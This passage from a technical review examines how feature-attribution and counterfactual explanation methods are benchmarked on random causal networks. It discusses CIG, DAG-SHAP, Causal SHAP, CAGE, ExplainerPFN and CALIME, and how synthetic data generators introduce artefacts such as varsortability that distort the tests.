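Another approach is to look for causal information inside the model. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) examines TabPFN, a classifier for tabular data pre-trained entirely on synthetic datasets. The researchers trained a decoder to reconstruct the causal graph from TabPFN's internal representations, and found the causal information mostly in the middle layers. But a model can contain this information without using it to make predictions, and TabPFN could still rely on features that are effects of the target. Testing it on data collected after an intervention would show whether it does.

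## Do methods that are given the causal graph do better?

Methods that are given the causal graph mostly do better in tests by their own developers. But in some of these tests, the ground truth is nearly the same quantity that the winning method computes, so a win is weak evidence of which method is better.

Graph-aware explainers, such as causal and asymmetric Shapley values, take the causal graph of the features as input, along with the model and the data. The largest test on random networks was of a newer method, causal integrated gradients (CIG), which Michiels and colleagues introduced in October 2026.

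### Sending credit back along the arrows

Ordinary integrated gradients moves the input in a straight line from a baseline b, such as all zeros, to its actual value x. At each small step, the method credits each feature with the model's slope in that feature times the distance the feature moved. CIG follows the same line but splits each feature's movement into a part that the feature's parents account for and a remainder, and it credits the first part to the parents.

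Let α run from 0 to 1 along the line, and let each feature be x_j = c_j(parents of j) + h_j(α), where c_j is the mechanism and h_j the remainder. For a model with output F, feature i receives

$$R_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha \;+\; \sum_{j \in ch(i)} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{\partial c_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d x_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

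The first term is the direct part, and the second runs through the feature's children. This version traces credit back along one arrow, and a second-order version traces it back along two. In both, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(b). A feature that the model doesn't use can still receive credit if it affects one that the model uses.

Michiels and colleagues illustrate the method with two equally weighted features, one of which fully determines the other. Suppose X₂ always equals X₁, both average 0, and the model outputs X₁ + X₂. When both are 1, the methods divide the output of 2 as follows. The last row is the CATE, which here is how much the output changes when one feature is set to its actual value instead of the baseline.

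| | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 1 | 1 |
| Causal Shapley values | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| CIG | 2 | 0 |
| CATE | 2 | 1 |

CIG matches the CATE for the root, X₁. In a linear network with a linear model, it does so for every root if it traces all the paths from that root. Integrated gradients, by contrast, match the CATE with a linear model for every feature that affects no other feature, such as X₂. CIG credits such a feature only with what its parents don't explain.

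### A benchmark with up to 1,000 features

For their benchmark, Michiels and colleagues generated five random graphs at each of ten sizes, from 100 to 1,000 features. The graphs had a maximum depth of 2 and an expected five neighbours per feature. Root features were pure noise. Every other feature was Gaussian noise plus one of three functions, chosen with equal probability: a weighted sum of its parents, the hyperbolic tangent of such a sum, or an interaction between two parents. The target was a random linear combination of 20% of the features, plus noise. They trained a lasso, which is a linear model, and explained 100 of its predictions per graph. They scored each method by the Spearman correlation between its attributions and the CATEs.

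For root nodes, CIG reached a nearly perfect correlation, and causal Shapley values came close to it. Conditional SHAP and ordinary integrated gradients had much lower correlations. CIG also scored highest across all features. It ran in minutes, while the Shapley-based methods took hours, but ordinary integrated gradients were faster still.

Part of the result on the roots follows from algebra. The lasso is linear, and so are at least a third of the mechanisms, so CIG often computes exactly the quantity used as ground truth. The two differ when roots interact, because CIG divides the interaction between the roots, while the CATE of each root includes all of it. Scoring only the roots also leaves out the features for which integrated gradients are exact. The result for all features is therefore better evidence for CIG.

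Some of the small gap by which causal Shapley values trailed CIG may be sampling error. The researchers estimated the Shapley values from only 10 random feature orders and 50 background samples, and cut these to 4 and 10 for graphs with 464 or more features to save time. CIG also does worse when compute is limited. A variant that averaged over ten baselines with 10 steps each did worse than the version that took 100 steps from one baseline.

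In the main benchmark, CIG and causal Shapley values used the true mechanisms of the network. Anyone who has those mechanisms can calculate the CATE without an explainer by simulating two interventions per feature. CIG's advantage over this calculation is that its attributions add up to the prediction.

The true mechanisms are unknown in practice, so Michiels and colleagues repeated the test with only the arrows given. They learned each feature's mechanism from data as a sum of curves, one per parent. The correlations stayed close to those with the true mechanisms and far above those of integrated gradients. A sum of curves can't represent an interaction between parents, so, as expected, the errors in indirect credit followed the product of the two parents. When the researchers deleted one parent of a two-parent feature from the graph, the median error in the indirect effect was 74% for interactions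 and 79% for linear mechanisms. A method can therefore rank features well and still make large errors in the size of their effects.

### What if the graph is wrong?

Michiels and colleagues also corrupted the graph on purpose. They did this on the random networks and on data from Dyngen, a simulator of gene activity in single cells. In the Dyngen test, a neural network predicts how far a cell has developed from the activity of more than 2,300 genes. The correct answer is the set of transcription factors, genes that regulate other genes, that drive the simulated development. A score of 0 means a random ranking and 100 a perfect one. With the correct graph, CIG scored 97.8. With errors among the arrows that matter for development, it scored:

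| Error | 25% of arrows | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| Reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |
| Added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |

The random networks showed the same pattern. False arrows do little harm, probably because the learned mechanism gives them almost no weight. This explanation holds only if the true parents are still in the graph, because they make the false one redundant. The researchers tested each kind of error separately, so a graph with both missing and false arrows could give worse results than those in the last row.

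Reversed arrows are the most worrying error because data alone often cannot determine an arrow's direction. Some sensitivity to the graph is still desirable. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) tests a related method by deleting and adding arrows in a graph of census features, and argues that attributions should change when a new graph substantially changes which features can come before others.

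### DAG-SHAP: arrows as players

Other developers have tested graph-aware methods on a few small networks they designed themselves. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes DAG-SHAP, which applies the Shapley formula to arrows instead of features. If X₁ affects X₂ and the model uses both, there are three arrows: X₁ → X₂, X₁ → output and X₂ → output. Adding an arrow means sending the actual value of the feature where it starts along that arrow only. Arrows into a feature must be added before the arrows out of it, and a feature's attribution is the sum of the attributions of its outgoing arrows.

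DAG-SHAP is meant to fix a flaw in asymmetric Shapley values. These always add X₁ before X₂, so X₁ never gets credit for what it contributes once X₂ is known. DAG-SHAP can add the arrow from X₁ to the output last, which allows X₁ to get that credit.

The synthetic test has four features. X₁ and X₂ are uniform between 0 and 10, as are the noise terms U₃ and U₄, and

$$X_3 = X_1 + X_2 + U_3, \qquad X_4 = X_1 + X_2 + U_4, \qquad Y = X_1X_3 + X_2X_4$$

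To get a ground truth, Sun and colleagues split X₁ and X₂ into three copies each, one per outgoing arrow. They computed asymmetric causal Shapley values on the split graph and summed them over each variable's copies. The first two columns of numbers below are the reported mean absolute errors for a neural network and for boosted trees. The last column gives each method's average distance from DAG-SHAP, calculated from the definitions with the exact formula for Y in place of a trained model.

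| Method | Neural network | Boosted trees | Distance implied by the definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 4.21 | 0 |
| Marginal Shapley values | 19.80 | 21.30 | about 21 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 31.02 | 32.15 | – |
| Causal Shapley values | 58.75 | 33.98 | about 11 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 78.92 | 94.09 | 1.6 |

This benchmark is circular because its ground truth is essentially DAG-SHAP. Every feature in the split graph has a single outgoing arrow, so ordering the features amounts to ordering the original arrows. DAG-SHAP's error therefore reflects only imperfect estimation, and Sun and colleagues found that adjusting for sampling error reduced it from 6.84 to 3.12. The other methods' errors also include the difference between their definitions and DAG-SHAP's.

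Even that difference can't explain the two worst scores. For X₁ and X₃, asymmetric Shapley values differ from DAG-SHAP by |(X₁ − 5)(U₃ − 5)|/4, which never exceeds 6.25, and the same holds for X₂ and X₄ with U₄. By definition, causal and asymmetric Shapley values, which both use the graph, should have come closer to the truth than marginal values, whose reported errors fit the calculation well. Most of the two methods' reported error must come from something else, such as poor estimates of the features' distributions or a mistake in the code.

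DAG-SHAP also came first on two real datasets, one on census incomes and one on young men's wages, but the researchers built the ground truth for both in the same way.

### Causal SHAP: learning the graph first

*Causal SHAP* infers the graph with the PC algorithm, so the user does not need to supply one. The algorithm removes and directs arrows according to independence tests. *Causal SHAP* then estimates the strength of each arrow by regression, multiplies each feature's Shapley value by the feature's share of all causal effects on the target, and rescales the results so that they add up to the prediction again.

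One of its two synthetic datasets is about lung cancer. Smoking and stress both raise the risk of cancer and the consumption of coffee, but coffee does not affect cancer. The ground truth comes from running SHAP with only the two causes as features:

| | Ground truth | Causal SHAP | KernelSHAP | Asymmetric Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 5.22 | 5.35 | 3.24 | 5.94 |
| Stress | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 1.91 |
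| Coffee | – | 0 | 1.95 | −0.08 |

Once the PC algorithm finds the right graph, Causal SHAP is certain to give coffee a zero, because it gives zero to any feature with no causal path to the target, however the model uses that feature. Coffee adds no information about cancer risk to a model that has smoking and stress, so a well-trained model should ignore it. KernelSHAP's value of 1.95 suggests that this model used coffee. If so, KernelSHAP revealed a flaw in the model that Causal SHAP hid. *Position* (2024) makes the general point that a mismatch with a constructed ground truth may come from the model's bad behaviour, which is interesting in itself, rather than from a bad explainer.

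The scoring leaves out the hardest features. In the first dataset, coffee has no true value, so the error covers only smoking and stress. In the second, where diet and sleep affect cardiovascular risk through body mass index, the error covers diet and sleep but omits body mass index, the only direct cause. The paper reports a root mean squared error of 0.0167 for the first dataset, but this is the sum of the squared errors; the root mean squared error is 0.09. Correcting this doesn't change the ranking of the methods.

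Both graphs also contain colliders that determine the direction of every arrow, so the PC algorithm could recover them completely. It could not distinguish causes from effects in a chain such as M → Y → C, and random graphs would have included many such cases.

On two medical datasets without a known graph, the researchers added features to the model in order of importance and measured how well it predicted. Causal SHAP scored highest on both, by 0.0005 and 0.0008 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores varied by about 0.02 between runs, so these differences are not evidence of an advantage.

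### CAGE: importance for the whole model

*CAGE* (Breuer, Sauter et al., 2024) extends the idea from single predictions to a model's overall performance. Like the earlier method SAGE, it uses Shapley values to measure how much each feature reduces the model's average loss, but it sets the known features by intervention and draws the unknown ones from the causal network. It can work with a partial causal order when the full graph is unknown.

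In one of the three test networks, X₁ and X₃ are roots, and

$$X_2 = X_1 + X_3 + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = X_1 + 2X_2 + X_3 + \text{noise}$$

For a linear regression, SAGE ranks X₂ first because it has the largest coefficient, while CAGE ranks it last. Breuer and colleagues consider CAGE's ranking closer to the true causal contributions, but they don't calculate those contributions. Raising X₁, X₂ or X₃ by one unit raises Y by 3, 2 or 3 respectively, which supports their view. But X₂ has a larger effect than X₁ when each is raised by one standard deviation, so X₂ would not rank last by that measure.

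The results were weaker for a small neural network. In another test network, the root X₁ has the largest total effect on Y per unit of any feature, 2.6, because it acts through two other features, but CAGE gave it little importance. Breuer and colleagues suspect that complex models learn only correlations, and acknowledge that adding causal knowledge to an explanation doesn't mean the model relies on that knowledge.

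### Who had the graph, and who chose the truth?

A graph-aware method can win because it uses the graph well or simply because its rivals had no graph. The tests differ in how far they separate the two:

| Method tested | Ground truth | Rivals with the graph | Rivals without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIG (random networks) | CATE on the model's output | Causal Shapley values | Conditional SHAP, integrated gradients |
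| DAG-SHAP | Asymmetric causal Shapley values on a split graph | Causal and asymmetric Shapley values | Marginal and conditional SHAP |
| Causal SHAP | SHAP with only the causes as features | Asymmetric Shapley values, Shapley Flow | Three versions of SHAP |
| CAGE | No numerical truth | None | SAGE |

The CIG benchmark has the most independent ground truth of the four, because it uses conditional average treatment effects (CATEs), which are not attributions and do not come from path methods. On that benchmark, the only other method given the graph did nearly as well as CIG on the root nodes, so most of the gain over ordinary explainers seems to come from having the graph.

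Michiels and colleagues address this concern with the Dyngen data. All the simulated cells share one graph, but the right transcription factors differ between stages of development. CIG ranked the right factors highly in each of six stages, DeepSHAP did so in two, and integrated gradients in none. CIG therefore does more than reproduce the graph. But DeepSHAP and integrated gradients were not given the graph, so the comparison does not show that CIG uses it better than another method that was also given it would.

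Choosing a different but equally reasonable standard of truth can even reverse the ranking of the methods. In a third experiment, Michiels and colleagues explained a classifier that recognises blood cells exposed to interferon-β, an immune signal. CIG was best at finding the transcription factors that respond to the signal. But when the methods were judged by how many of their top ten genes had changed their activity, CIG scored only 34% to 52%, depending on the cell type, compared with 94% to 100% for DeepSHAP and integrated gradients. The researchers explain that CIG favours the regulators at the start of the process, whose activity often changes little.

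Using a ground truth from the method's own family is harmless if the aim is to test estimation. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) computes exact do-Shapley values, which measure effects on the target itself, from a known synthetic SCM. It then measures how closely several learned causal models reproduce them. A linear model does poorly and more flexible ones do better. The experiment is not meant to test whether do-Shapley values are the right explanation. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) also compares estimated do-Shapley values with the true ones.

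The developers' main defence is that graph-aware methods have a different purpose. Michiels and colleagues describe CIG as true to the data rather than to the model. It is meant to find causal drivers, given the graph, not to debug a model. That is a sensible goal for a biologist looking for genes to study, and it answers the objection that CIG assigns importance to features the model doesn't use. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who judge explainers by the model's behaviour, would count that importance as an error.

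But the CIG benchmark does not fully test this goal, because its CATE measures effects on the lasso's output rather than on the target. These effects are nearly the same in the benchmark, since the target is a sum of features and the lasso approximates that sum. They differ when a feature is caused by the target, like C in the five-node network (A → M ← B, M → Y → C).

None of the synthetic tests of these four methods includes an effect of the target among the features, although LIME and SHAP did worst in the Alberta thesis when one was included. The graph alone does not solve the problem, since causal Shapley values use it and still rank C first in the five-node network.

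## Can random networks test counterfactual explanations and train explainers?

Random networks can be used to test counterfactual explanations and train explainers, though the published work covers only some kinds of network. Because the network is known, researchers can calculate the exact probability of any alternative input that a counterfactual proposes. They can also generate unlimited datasets and compute explanations on them for training.

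### When is a counterfactual plausible?

A counterfactual explanation is an input close to the actual one that would get a different prediction. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that the model would have approved the loan if their salary had been €5,000 higher. Formally, for an input x and a distance d, it is the x′ that minimises d(x, x′) among all inputs with the desired prediction. This definition involves no causal model. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) distinguishes it from a branch of research that uses structural causal models.

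The closest such input can be unrealistic, such as a real estate loan of €500, so researchers also want counterfactuals to be plausible, which usually means probable under the data distribution. With real data, they have to estimate this probability. The benchmark for counterfactual methods developed in *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) uses density estimates and outlier detection. *PAR* (2026) points out that methods based on variational autoencoders, a type of generative neural network, have only inexact likelihoods.

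A generated network makes it possible to calculate the exact probability of a set of feature values by summing the joint probability over the target's values.

In the five-node network (A → M ← B, M → Y → C, with Y as the target), the most common row has all four features equal to 0, and the ideal classifier predicts Y = 0. Changing either M or C to 1 reverses the prediction:

| Change | Classifier's probability of Y = 1 | Probability of the new row | Total effect on Y |
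|---|---|---|---|
| M to 1 | 0.571 | 1.5% | 0.6 |
| C to 1 | 0.636 | 6.9% | 0 |

Both counterfactuals change one feature. The one that changes C is nearly five times as plausible, but it is useless as advice because C is an effect of Y.

### Random networks with the target as a root

Dandl, Blesch and colleagues (2024), in *COUNTARFACTUALS*, used exact probabilities to compare five counterfactual methods. They tested them on random networks of 5, 10 and 20 nodes, along with three hand-made datasets with two features each. They generated the networks as follows:

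1. Draw a random DAG with the target Y as a root. For each variable not yet linked to Y, add an arrow from Y with probability 0.5.
2. Make 20% of the nodes categorical, always including Y, and the rest continuous.
3. For each variable, compute h, the sine of a weighted sum of its parents, and then g = β + β₁h + β₂h². A categorical variable is 1 with a probability given by the sigmoid of g. A continuous variable is normally distributed around a value that depends on g.
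4. Keep the dataset only if 40% to 60% of the labels are 1, XGBoost reaches more than 95% accuracy, and 30% to 70% of its predictions are 1.

The researchers trained XGBoost on 5,000 rows from each dataset and generated counterfactuals for ten further rows. The methods differ in how they propose new inputs and in how they estimate plausibility:

| Method | Source of new inputs | Plausibility estimate |
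|---|---|---|
| MOC | Evolutionary search | Distance to the nearest real row |
| MOCCTREE | The same search, with new values drawn from conditional distributions | Distance to the nearest real row |
| NICE | Copies values one by one from a similar row with the desired prediction | Reconstruction error of an autoencoder |
| MOCARF | Evolutionary search, with new values drawn from an adversarial random forest | Density from the forest |
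| ARF | Drawn directly from an adversarial random forest | Density from the forest |

MOCARF and ARF are the new methods. Building an adversarial random forest involves training a random forest to distinguish real rows from artificial ones, using it to generate more realistic artificial rows, and repeating this until the forest can no longer distinguish them.

On average, ARF and MOCARF produced more plausible counterfactuals than the other three methods, while staying nearly as close to the original row. ARF was also the fastest. On the networks with 10 and 20 nodes, the two new methods did better on a combined measure of plausibility, closeness and the number of features changed.

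Knowing the network also let Dandl and colleagues check how closely two plausibility estimates matched the exact probabilities in ranking counterfactuals. The median rank correlation was 0.84 for the forest's density and 0.69 for the distance to the nearest row. A counterfactual can be close to a single real row and still be in a region with very little data, which is a weakness of the distance. The difference between the correlations was highly significant (p < 0.00001), but the test compares up to 300 pairs of correlations from only a few datasets, so the p-value overstates the evidence.

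Because the target is a root, predicting it is more like diagnosing a disease from its symptoms than deciding on a loan, where a higher salary may help the applicant repay. Every counterfactual in these networks changes the prediction without changing the target, so the test can't show whether a method suggests useful actions. Dandl and colleagues warn against reading plausible counterfactuals as recommendations, because recommendations require causal knowledge. To test recommendations, a researcher could choose a target that has causes, make each proposed change as an intervention in the network, and check whether the target changes.

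The filter in step 4 also excludes rare outcomes and noisy problems. It would reject the five-node network, where even the ideal classifier is right only 83.4% of the time. When a classifier is more than 95% accurate, probably few rows lie near the boundary between the classes. The nearest counterfactual is then more likely to be implausible, which may give methods that model the density a larger advantage than on noisier data.

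### Training an explainer on random networks

Random networks can also be training data. Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, built an explainer for people who can see a model's inputs and predictions but cannot run the model, such as outside auditors of a lender. It has a similar design to TabPFN, the classifier pre-trained on synthetic datasets. To generate each training example, the researchers:

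1. drew a random graph of 2 to 10 nodes using growth with redirection, and gave each arrow a random function, such as a sine, a logarithm or a step
2. generated data, picked some variables as features and one as a binary target, and discarded the others
3. trained a neural network with one hidden layer to predict the target
4. computed the neural network's SHAP values, exactly if there were few features and by sampling otherwise.

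ExplainerPFN trained on hundreds of thousands of such datasets and learned to predict the SHAP values from only the features and the model's predictions. A final step adjusts its output so that each row's attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average.

No method can always recover a model's SHAP values from this information. If two features always have the same value, a model that uses only the first makes the same predictions as one that uses only the second, but the two models have different marginal Shapley values. ExplainerPFN's target is the average attribution across the models that fit, weighted by how common they were in training. If the two models were equally common, it should give each feature half the credit.

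ExplainerPFN's training labels are SHAP values of trained models, which are computed without using the graph. It therefore isn't trained to find causes, even though the causes are known for every training dataset. Fonseca and Stoyanovich nevertheless describe its attributions as true to the data.

The researchers tested ExplainerPFN on 11 real datasets with 4 to 10 features. For comparison, they gave TabPFN a few rows with their correct SHAP values and had it predict the rest. These are the correlations with the exact SHAP values, averaged over the datasets:

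| Explainer | SHAP examples provided | Random forest explained | Neural network explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExplainerPFN | 0 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| TabPFN | 2 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| TabPFN | 4 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| TabPFN | 6 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| TabPFN | 8 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| TabPFN | 10 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

ExplainerPFN is thus about as accurate as TabPFN with four to eight examples. With two examples, TabPFN's average correlation is close to zero, although Fonseca and Stoyanovich state that methods like it can be highly accurate with only two. ExplainerPFN's results vary widely. For random forests, its correlation ranges from 0.90 on a dataset about forged banknotes to 0.10 on one about flags.

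The comparison leaves out the simple alternative of training a new model to imitate the predictions and running SHAP on that model. This needs no more information than ExplainerPFN has, so including it would show whether the pre-training helps.

Individual explanations can be badly wrong. In a case study on predicting public health insurance coverage from age, education, income and sex, the overall correlation was 0.32. In one row, ExplainerPFN gave three of the four features the wrong sign. SHAP showed sex as a strong positive influence in this row, while ExplainerPFN showed it as a strong negative one. An auditor looking for discrimination in that case would have been misled about its direction.

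### Can it recover the graph?

Fonseca and Stoyanovich also used 50 random networks to test whether ExplainerPFN's attributions reveal the causal graph. They removed the target and treated each remaining variable in turn as the prediction to explain. If variable k had a large average attribution for variable j, they drew an arrow from k to j. They kept only the strongest arrows and counted the edits needed to turn the result into the true graph.

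The reconstructed graphs were closer to the true graphs than those built from random importances, but the researchers call the success mild. In the example they show, ExplainerPFN found two groups of connected variables but missed the connection between the groups.

The direction of the arrows is a likely source of errors. A cause and its effect each help to predict the other, so both can receive large attributions. The experiment also has no comparison with an algorithm designed to infer graphs, such as the PC algorithm.

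### Learning the generator's habits

An explainer trained on random networks may learn patterns specific to the generator. Growth with redirection produces trees, so ExplainerPFN was probably never trained on features that affect the target by two routes. It may handle such features badly, but a test on networks from the same generator would not reveal this.

ExplainerPFN did consistently well on synthetic data but unevenly on real data, which had stronger correlations and more skewed features. Its accuracy also fell as the number of features grew, down to a correlation of 0.13 for synthetic datasets with 50 features. The largest training graphs had only 10 nodes, so the decline may partly reflect a lack of suitable training data. All the models in its training data were small neural networks, but this seems to have done little harm, since ExplainerPFN explained random forests at least as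 well.

In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how much the choice of synthetic data matters. They trained a small version of TabPFN on 5,000 synthetic datasets and evaluated it on 22 real ones. Then they removed the 5% of training datasets that seemed most influential and retrained it. Its average score, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell by 0.013, compared with 0.002 when they removed 5% at random. Removing the least influential 5% raised the score by 0.003. These are small effects on predictions, and explanations could be more or less sensitive to the choice of training data.

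Models trained on synthetic data can still produce accurate explanations. Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, trained a classifier called ShapPFN on 256,000 synthetic datasets with two to five features each. It outputs Shapley values along with each prediction. On real datasets with few features, these explained 96% of the variance in KernelSHAP's values and took an average of 0.06 seconds to compute, compared with 610 seconds for KernelSHAP. ShapPFN has an easier task than ExplainerPFN because it explains its own predictions, while ExplainerPFN must infer how an unseen model works.

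### LIME with a causal neighbourhood

Random networks can also test individual parts of an explainer. *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Cinquini and Guidotti, 2022) introduces CALIME, a version of LIME that uses a causal graph when it makes altered copies of an input. Ordinary LIME might take a 24-year-old with a high-school education and change only the education to a PhD, which is implausible at that age. If the graph has an arrow from age to education, CALIME changes education only when it changes age.

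CALIME learns the graph from data. It then fits a distribution to each root and trains a regression model to predict every other variable from its parents. To make an altered copy, it draws new values for some of the roots and recomputes the variables that depend on them. The remaining steps are the same as in LIME.

Cinquini and Guidotti compared the two methods on real datasets. The table shows how well the linear model fits the classifier's output (R², where higher is better) and the average distance from an altered copy to the nearest real row (lower is better):

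| Dataset | R², LIME | R², CALIME | Distance, LIME | Distance, CALIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Red wine | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Image segments | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Breast cancer | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

CALIME also beat two other variants of LIME on both measures, but it takes about ten times as long as LIME and works only with continuous features. Its explanations were more stable than LIME's only when they used more than four features.

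The distances support the claim that CALIME's copies are more realistic. The R² values are weaker evidence that its explanations are better, because each method's linear model is scored on that method's own copies, and CALIME's may be easier to fit. CALIME also adds no noise when it recomputes a variable from its parents. If education rises in a nearly straight line with age, the two are strongly correlated in the copies, and the linear model gives little indication of which one the classifier uses.

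CALIME's graph comes from an algorithm that Cinquini, Giannotti and Guidotti developed for GENCDA, a generator that imitates real datasets (*Boosting Synthetic Data Generation with Effective Nonlinear Causal Discovery*, 2021). The algorithm first looks for groups of variables whose values often occur together. Within each group, it fits a nonlinear regression in both directions. If the errors are independent of the input in only one direction, it draws the arrow that way. With five variables, looking for groups first cuts the running time from over an hour to about a second.

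To test the algorithm, Cinquini and colleagues wrote a separate random network generator. It draws 5 to 20 nodes and at most half as many arrows, combines each node's parents using functions such as sines and logarithms, and adds uniform noise. On ten such graphs with ten datasets each, 91% of the arrows the algorithm found were correct, but it found only 51% of the true arrows.

If its error rate were similar on real data, CALIME would miss about half of the causal links and could still produce copies that violate the missed links. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) also relies on a learned graph and warns that errors in it can let through implausible counterfactuals or reject valid ones.

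Cinquini and Guidotti tested CALIME only on real data, where they could not check whether the learned graph or the explanations were correct. On the banknote data, CALIME learned that entropy affects variance, which affects a third measure called curtosis, and it gave variance and curtosis more importance than LIME did. Cinquini and Guidotti consider this explanation more meaningful, but all three are measurements of the same image, so it isn't clear that one causes another. The random-network generator would allow a stricter test, in which a researcher could run CALIME with the learned graph and again with the true one to measure how much of its error comes from mistakes in the learned graph.

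## How far do random networks resemble real data?

Random networks differ from real data partly because the methods used to generate them introduce patterns of their own. Most of the evidence comes from causal discovery, the field that infers causal graphs from data, where some algorithms scored well by exploiting these patterns. None of the studies covered here measured how the patterns affect attribution scores, so the effects given below are calculated from small examples.

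### Variance that gives away the causal order

Variance tends to grow along the arrows of a linear network. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) introduced varsortability to measure this. It is roughly the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. A value of 1 means that sorting the variables by variance gives a correct causal order, while 0.5 means that variance contains no information about the order.

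For a single arrow A → B with weight w,

$$\mathrm{Var}(B) = w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(N_B)$$

where N_B is the noise in B. If |w| is above 1, B has the higher variance whatever the noise. A common recipe draws |w| uniformly between 0.5 and 2, and the standard deviation of the noise from the same range. If nothing else connects the two variables, the effect then has the higher variance at least two-thirds of the time, and more than 93% of the time if A is a root.

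Across whole graphs, varsortability averaged above 0.94 in linear simulations and above 0.71 in common nonlinear ones. It was only 0.57 on a real dataset about signalling proteins, using a graph that experts had agreed on. Reisach and colleagues wrote a deliberately naive algorithm that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. On raw simulated data, it matched two leading algorithms, NOTEARS and GOLEM. NOTEARS did far worse once the researchers standardised every column to mean 0 and variance 1.

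LIME and SHAP don't estimate a causal order, so they can't use variance in this way, but variance still affects the size of their attributions. Suppose Y = R + D + noise, where R is a root with variance 1 and D is the fourth variable in a chain whose weights and noise variances are all 1. D then has a variance of 4. In a linear model, global SHAP values are proportional to the coefficient times the feature's standard deviation, so D's value is twice R's, even though a one-unit increase in either raises Y by the same amount. This is the units problem suspected in the Alberta thesis, except that here the generator consistently inflates the attributions of features late in the causal order.

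The pattern can also make a useless explanation look good. In the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → Y, ranking the features by variance puts the direct cause first without using the classifier. If Y had an effect among the features, the same ranking would put that effect first. A test on raw linear data should therefore report the score of a variance ranking, especially if the generator always picks a target without children.

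### What standardising leaves behind

Standardising removes differences in variance but leaves the correlations unchanged. Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, found a second pattern there. The share of a variable's variance that all the other variables explain, its R², also tends to grow along the arrows. They call this R²-sortability. In a chain of five variables with weights and noise variances of 1, the numbers are:

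| | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ | X₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Share of variance from own noise | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 20% |
| Correlation with parent | – | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| R² given all other variables | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Standardising changes only the first row. (R² falls at the end because X₅ has no child to help predict it.)

Reisach and colleagues prove that as a chain gets longer, its last variable becomes perfectly predictable if the average of log|w| is above zero. Weights between 0.5 and 2 meet this condition, with an average of 0.155, but weights between 0.25 and 1, the range in graphical_models, don't. In a chain with weights of 0.5, the variance levels off at 1.33, but the effect of a variable four arrows away is only 0.06, which is hard to detect.

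Attribution scores should depend on the target's position in the causal order, because later variables are more predictable. In the chain with weights of 1, X_i alone explains a share i/j of the variance of a later variable X_j. If the target is X₃, a model that uses the grandparent X₁ instead of the parent X₂ explains one-third of the variance instead of two-thirds. If the target is X₁₀, using the grandparent X₈ instead of the parent X₉ lowers the share only from 0.9 to 0.8. Late in the chain, a model can therefore rely on the wrong feature and lose little accuracy, and a correct explanation of that model would get a low score.

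Standardising also changes the ground truth. A weight w from X_i to Y becomes wσ_i/σ_Y, where σ_i and σ_Y are the original standard deviations. In the example with R and D, the two weights start equal but have a ratio of 1 to 2 after standardising, the same ratio in which SHAP divides the credit. A tester who standardised the columns but kept the original weights as the truth would record a total absolute error of 0.33 for a perfect explanation.

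**Near-violations of faithfulness.** Random networks are commonly generated with weights kept away from zero so that every arrow is detectable. *Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery* (Andrews and Kummerfeld, 2024) shows that standardising the variables removes this protection. More than half of the standardised weights fell below 0.3, a usual cutoff for discarding arrows. Many variables had almost no noise, and some weights were close to 10. Weights that large require nearly identical parents whose effects cancel.

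An extreme case shows what such parents do to an explanation. Let X₁ have variance 1, let X₂ equal X₁ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and let

$$Y = 10X_2 - 10X_1 + \text{noise}$$

with a noise variance of 1. X₁ is uncorrelated with Y, and X₂ has a correlation of only 0.07 with it. For a row with X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 1.1, the marginal Shapley values of a perfect model are −10 and +11, which almost cancel. The total effect of X₁ is zero, because its direct effect of −10 cancels its effect of +10 through X₂. SHAP would therefore give almost half the credit to a feature that total effects rank as irrelevant.

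### Graphs and tables that random draws favour

Putting the variables in a random order and then joining pairs doesn't make all graphs equally likely. Andrews and Kummerfeld give an example with three variables and exactly two arrows, where chains make up half of the possible graphs but only a third of the draws.

If the tester picks the target at random, the target has an indirect cause in 11% of draws, compared with 17% if all graphs were equally likely. It shares a child with an otherwise unconnected feature (a suppressor) in 22% of draws, compared with 17%. An average score would therefore penalise explainers less for missing indirect causes than a uniform mix of graphs would and, if the ground truth is defined as the target's causes, more for crediting suppressors. Real systems need not follow a uniform mix either.

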